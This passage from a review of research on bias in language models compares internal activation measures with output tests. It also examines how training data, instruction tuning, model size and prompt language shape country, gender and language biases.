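The hiring test offers even less evidence of a hidden bias. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller write that the internal signals did differ between groups, but their appendix reports no significant differences in these scores either. For example, Gemma-2-2B's average expertise score ranged only from 34.91 for White women to 35.07 for White men. The expertise direction influences hiring, but the applicants' names barely changed the model's score on it. The test was also too small to rule out a modest bias in the decisions.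 With 111 résumés, each group's hiring rate for Gemma-2-2B has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a gap of three to five points would be easy to miss.

### When it is worth looking inside

Internal measures matter most when another program uses a model's activations directly. Search engines and screening tools often rank images or documents by comparing embeddings, so there is no written answer to check. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. When the person's gender was unclear, the models' activations leaned female for a florist, a nurse and a preschool teacher, but some or most of the models answered "male" when they had to choose. A test of their answers would therefore find a bias towards men, while an image search based on the same activations might favour women. Whoever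 runs the search engine needs to test its rankings directly.

Internal activations are also useful for repairing a bias that an output test has already found. Karvonen and Marks did this with their hiring models, but they needed another test of the models' decisions to show that the repair had worked.

An internal measure is much harder to justify as a pass-or-fail test. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could ask AI companies to show that adding a demographic difference vector doesn't systematically change a model's decisions. Finding such a difference in a model doesn't help much in choosing between models, because all three they tested had one, as probably would any model that can tell which names are more common among Black Americans. The result of the steering test would depend on how large a vector the regulator added, and Llama-3.1 might pass simply because its output became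 incoherent. A workable rule would need to limit the vector's size, based on how much real applications differ, and compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

A model that does not represent race internally is not necessarily safer. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) examined how models interpret "black" and "white" when the words could mean either colours or races. It argues that a model that fails to represent race is less likely to activate its safeguards against racism, and so produces more biased answers. The paper presents this explanation only as plausible, but it is a reason not to treat a low internal score as proof of fairness.

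A lender with a limited budget would usually do better to test more kinds of applications than to inspect the model's activations. Such tests show what happens to applicants when the difference is at its natural size, and they work on commercial models whose activations are not available. If the lender can also inspect the activations, doing so may help it choose what to test next, such as applications close to the cut-off, where even a small effect could change the decision.

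## What makes the bias larger or smaller

A developer can find a bias without knowing how to reduce it. The likely causes are the model's training text, its later instruction tuning, its size, and the language of the prompt. The evidence for these causes varies in strength. Studies of training text mostly report correlations, while studies of instruction tuning and size compare finished models, which often differ in several ways. Only the language of the prompt is easy to change while keeping nearly everything else the same.

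### Countries in the training text

The simplest explanation for many of these biases is that models are trained on far more text about some countries than others. This is hard to check because texts are seldom labelled by country. *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) matches each name in a dataset to its entry in the public database Wikidata, then looks up the country. Albert Einstein, for example, counts for both Germany, where he was born, and the United States, where he died.

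The datasets that researchers use to build and test systems for recognising names and answering questions cover countries unevenly. In one Swahili dataset, only about 17% of the names belonged to the five countries where most Swahili speakers live, and 156 countries and territories did not appear at all. Across four question-answering datasets, the size of a country's economy predicted how often it appeared better than its population or GDP per person did. Total GDP explained 51% to 56% of the variation, population 27% to 40%, and GDP per person 13% to 18%.

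Those datasets are tiny compared with the text that models learn from. Newer counts cover more but also have gaps. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 13,462 dataset records from research papers on language technology. Only 18.2% clearly documented which countries the data represented. Five countries (the US, China, India, the UK and Germany) accounted for 36.4% of the links between datasets and countries, and 39 of 197 countries had none. The researchers warn that a zero may reflect missing documentation rather than a lack of data. A dataset's language isn't enough to identify the countries it represents, since a dataset in Spanish may represent only some of the countries where people speak it.

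*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched for state media articles in FineWeb, a huge public collection of web pages for training models, and found more than 10,000 pages each for 136 countries. Governments' own accounts of events therefore reach the training data, although a page count doesn't show how much they influence a model. Some training sets are also mostly in English, which made up 89.7% of the text for Llama 2, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025).

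Web text also represents people unevenly. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (Dunn and Adams, 2020) found a correlation of only 0.49 between the amount of web text from a place and its population. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that captions used to train image models mention the US, the UK and Canada too often and African and South American countries too rarely, although Japanese captions mention Japan most.

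Some model behaviour follows these counts. Models name more countries in languages with more text online, and Godey and colleagues found slightly smaller location errors for countries that appear more often in the training text. But wealth, internet access and the amount of text tend to rise together, so a correlation can't separate their effects. As an exception to the pattern, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the opinions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, were surprisingly close to those of people in Slovakia and Mongolia but not especially close to those of people in China.

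A better test is to change the training text and train the model again. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a general procedure for this, with case studies on factual knowledge and gender bias. For places, the closest experiment is *MAPLE* (2026), which trained models of 500 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on news articles. Some models were also trained on each article's web address, country and continent. These models became better at giving the right answer for a particular country, even though the researchers kept the location information in the test questions the same. The web address alone provided most of the improvement.

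This experiment changed the labels on the articles but not the number of articles about each country. It shows that models can learn more about places from the same news, but it doesn't show that more text about Chad would make a model describe Chad more favourably. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) cites research suggesting that adding local text is typically not enough to improve local knowledge or produce more favourable descriptions. *Computational Orientalism* (2026) cites a study of six models built for Indian languages, in which the average American's survey answers were a better guide to Indian values than any of the models. It suggests that such models still absorb a Western outlook because so much of their training text is Western.

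### Before and after instruction tuning

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version gives stronger evidence than comparing two unrelated models, because both versions learned from the same original text. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) made this comparison for seven models from American, French and Chinese companies. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Their results seem to conflict with those of three studies from earlier sections.

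| Study | What the score measures | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Elbouanani and colleagues | How consistently a name shifts a judgement that the text already settles | Lower |
| Mor-Lan and colleagues, US score | How often a response includes the American answer | Higher |
| Mor-Lan and colleagues, regional score | How unevenly responses cover countries that share a language | Usually lower |
| Fernandez de Landa and colleagues | How far a model's examples concentrate on a few countries | Higher in 11 of 12 comparisons |
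| Bladon and Bent | How strongly a model sides with some countries over others | Higher in six of seven models |

After tuning, the same model might rely more on the evidence in a sentence about Algeria, add the American emergency number to a correct local one, and choose Japan whenever it gives an example.

The drop in bias after tuning in the name-swap audit is the least certain result. Elbouanani and colleagues report an average bias of 0.346 for tuned models and 0.432 for base models, but they print the same two numbers for a different quantity, the variation in scores between languages. They give the drop a Cohen's d of 0.086, which is the difference between the two averages without the required division by a standard deviation. Both averages are also much higher than the paper's other figures for the size of the bias, which range from 0.07 to 0.22. In one sentence they describe the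 bias as weaker in the base models. The charts are better evidence that tuning lowers the bias. The base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are clearly further from neutral than the tuned versions, although both versions of Llama-3-8B are close to neutral.

A drop would make sense in that test, because a model that follows instructions better should rely more on the sentence and less on the name. In Bladon and Bent's disputes, nothing in the text shows who was right, so the model has to rely on something else. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, but the tuned version favoured it by odds of about 18:1. Telling the tuned model to be as neutral as possible reduced the odds on the "more justifiably" question from about 22:1 to 4:1. Among invented countries, the tuned model rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest.

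In six of the seven models, tuning moved the answers in the direction one might expect from the developer's location, which for Western companies meant against China. With so few models, this could be chance (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The paper's title is also too strong because, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge, tuning may have only made existing preferences visible. Mistral's base version, for example, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%, so its score could hardly reveal a preference. The hiring comparison by Wang, Shen and Thaler had a similar problem, since their base models barely reacted to qualifications either.

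For questions that don't name a country, the explanation is that tuned models list more answers. Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a base model might say "112", which is right for Spain, while a tuned model might say "112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico and the United States". The second response raises the US score because it includes the American answer, but it also covers the Spanish-speaking countries more evenly. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that, across models, a larger rise in the number of valid answers was strongly correlated with a larger rise in the US score (0.95). The correlation with lower regional bias was weaker (0.47) and not significant. Part of the first correlation is built into the score, since a longer list is more likely to include the American answer, although a tuned model could add other countries and leave out the US.

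Tuning can also make a model name more countries while drawing a larger share of its examples from a few of them. Suppose a base model gives 100 examples, ten from each of ten countries. After tuning, its 100 examples cover 20 countries, but 82 of the examples come from Japan and the US. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The number of countries rose from 109 to 174, while the evenness of the spread, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.66. They write that evenness fell in every model, but their table shows it rising from 0.70 to 0.71 in Gemma-2-9B.

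The same study gives the best evidence of when the change happens, because it tested the OLMo models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. The first stage after the base model is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For OLMo-2-7B, evenness fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at this stage and was 0.64 in the final version. For the larger OLMo-2-32B, it fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and then rose to 0.71. The example answers are therefore the first thing to examine as a possible cause, but nobody has yet shown which of them matter. The researchers ran this comparison only in English.

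### Larger models

In the name-swap audit, larger models had an average bias of 0.105 and smaller ones 0.076, a small effect (d = 0.29). But the models also differed in ways other than size. The Llama-3-8B models were among the least biased, but the base version of Qwen3-14B, which is not much larger, was among the most biased. Comparing models within one family is more informative, and the tuned Qwen2.5-72B deviated further from neutral than the tuned Qwen2.5-32B.

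The audit's score reflects how consistent a bias is more than how far it moves the probabilities, so larger models may have more consistent biases rather than stronger ones. Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size. Qwen3 scored 0.217 and Qwen2.5 scored 0.182, a negligible difference by effect size (d = 0.05).

Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that larger models had higher US scores, both before and after tuning. Godey and colleagues found that larger models made smaller location errors for every continent, but that these errors were more unequal in relative terms.

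The results of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues don't fit this trend. When the tuned Qwen2.5 models chose countries, the evenness of their choices was 0.62 at 7 billion parameters, 0.61 at 32 billion and 0.60 at 72 billion. The two Llama models scored 0.66 and 0.65. Of the two tuned OLMo-2 models, the larger scored 0.71 and the smaller 0.64. So size seems to have little effect on how often a model chooses the same few countries. Together, these comparisons give no reason to expect a larger model to be less biased, but they don't establish that size itself causes bias.

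### The language of the prompt

As an experiment within their audit, Elbouanani and colleagues gave the same models the same sentences in three languages. The average size of the bias was 0.203 in English, 0.088 in Russian and 0.085 in Chinese. The direction of the biases was the same in all three languages.

The models were also less accurate in the other languages. On the country tasks, average F1 was 0.745 in English, 0.718 in Russian and 0.640 in Chinese. Random errors make the effect of a name less consistent from one sentence to the next, which lowers the bias score even if the underlying preference is just as strong. Imperfect translations could also lower it, although native speakers checked them. The lower scores therefore don't show that a developer could halve the bias by translating the prompts.

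The models also did not favour a country when prompted in its own language. Russian names averaged −0.031 in Russian and 0.001 in English. Elbouanani and colleagues report the same pattern for Chinese names, but the order in which they print the two averages (0.021 and −0.054) implies the opposite. Their maps do show China scoring lower in Chinese. They take this as a sign that the models apply associations learned from English text to every language. This explanation is plausible, but the differences are small and the audit did not test it.

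Bladon and Bent got mixed results with other languages. Five of their seven tuned models became more favourable to China in Chinese, which could easily be chance, while Qwen became less favourable. The French model Mistral disfavoured France in English but slightly favoured it in French. These two scores are hard to compare, because Mistral gave the permitted answers a combined probability of only 9% in English, compared with 60% in French.

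The language of the prompt has a more obvious effect when the model chooses the country. In the culture questions of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, models mostly picked a country where people speak the prompt's language.

### When sources in different languages disagree

In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested which claim a model reports when news articles in different languages contradict each other. They gave 12 models collections of up to 34 articles, about 25,000 words, in two languages. Two of the articles contained invented sentences that contradicted each other. In one example, the English article names John Delcroft as the original singer of the band Cinderfax, while the Chinese article names John Ashwren. The researchers asked the models who the singer was, then swapped the languages of the two articles and asked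 again. A model that answers Ashwren the first time and Delcroft the second has followed the Chinese article both times.

The models hardly ever mentioned the contradiction. With the longest collections, GPT-5.2 gave just one of the two names in 2,385 of 2,400 answers. The researchers asked for only the full name, which discourages explanation, but the models still didn't mention most contradictions without that instruction. The researchers ran the models that can reason before answering at their lowest reasoning setting, so more reasoning might help.

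Östling and Kurfalı report that language decided the answer in less than a tenth of cases, but this seems to be a mistake. In the longest collections, the highest count for any two languages was GPT-5-mini's for English and Russian, where language decided 97 comparisons, 93 of them in favour of English. They divide this by 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten language pairs. Each pair has only 120, so language decided about 81% of the English-Russian comparisons. Over all ten pairs, GPT-5-mini followed English 221 times and Russian 38 times, which is more than a fifth of the 1,200 comparisons even without counting the other three languages.

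Across all 12 models, sources in Russian were chosen less often than sources in English, Chinese, German or Turkish, whatever the length of the collection. In the longest collections, the models tended to prefer sources in Chinese. Many models also preferred sources in the language of the question, and GPT-5-nano almost always chose the Russian source when the question was in Russian.

The amount of training text can't easily explain this, since the models often preferred Turkish to English. The script can't easily explain it either, because Russian and Chinese both use non-Latin scripts but had opposite results. The models also had no comparable trouble finding the answer when all the articles were in Russian. Because the experiment changed only the language, it is good evidence that language affects which source a model follows, but the reason is still unknown.

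The models' country of origin made less difference than one might expect. When language decided between English and Russian, the estimated odds in favour of English were about 15 to 1 for Western models and 25 to 1 for Chinese ones. The Chinese models never followed a Russian source over a Turkish one when language decided. Unlike the Western models, they also had a weak overall bias against English. Between Chinese and English, for example, they favoured Chinese by about 4 to 1, while Western models were nearly neutral. Only three of the 12 models were Chinese, and one of these, Yi-1.5-9B, failed to give either name in more than half of its answers on the longest collections. All three were small, so these differences may not hold for larger Chinese models.
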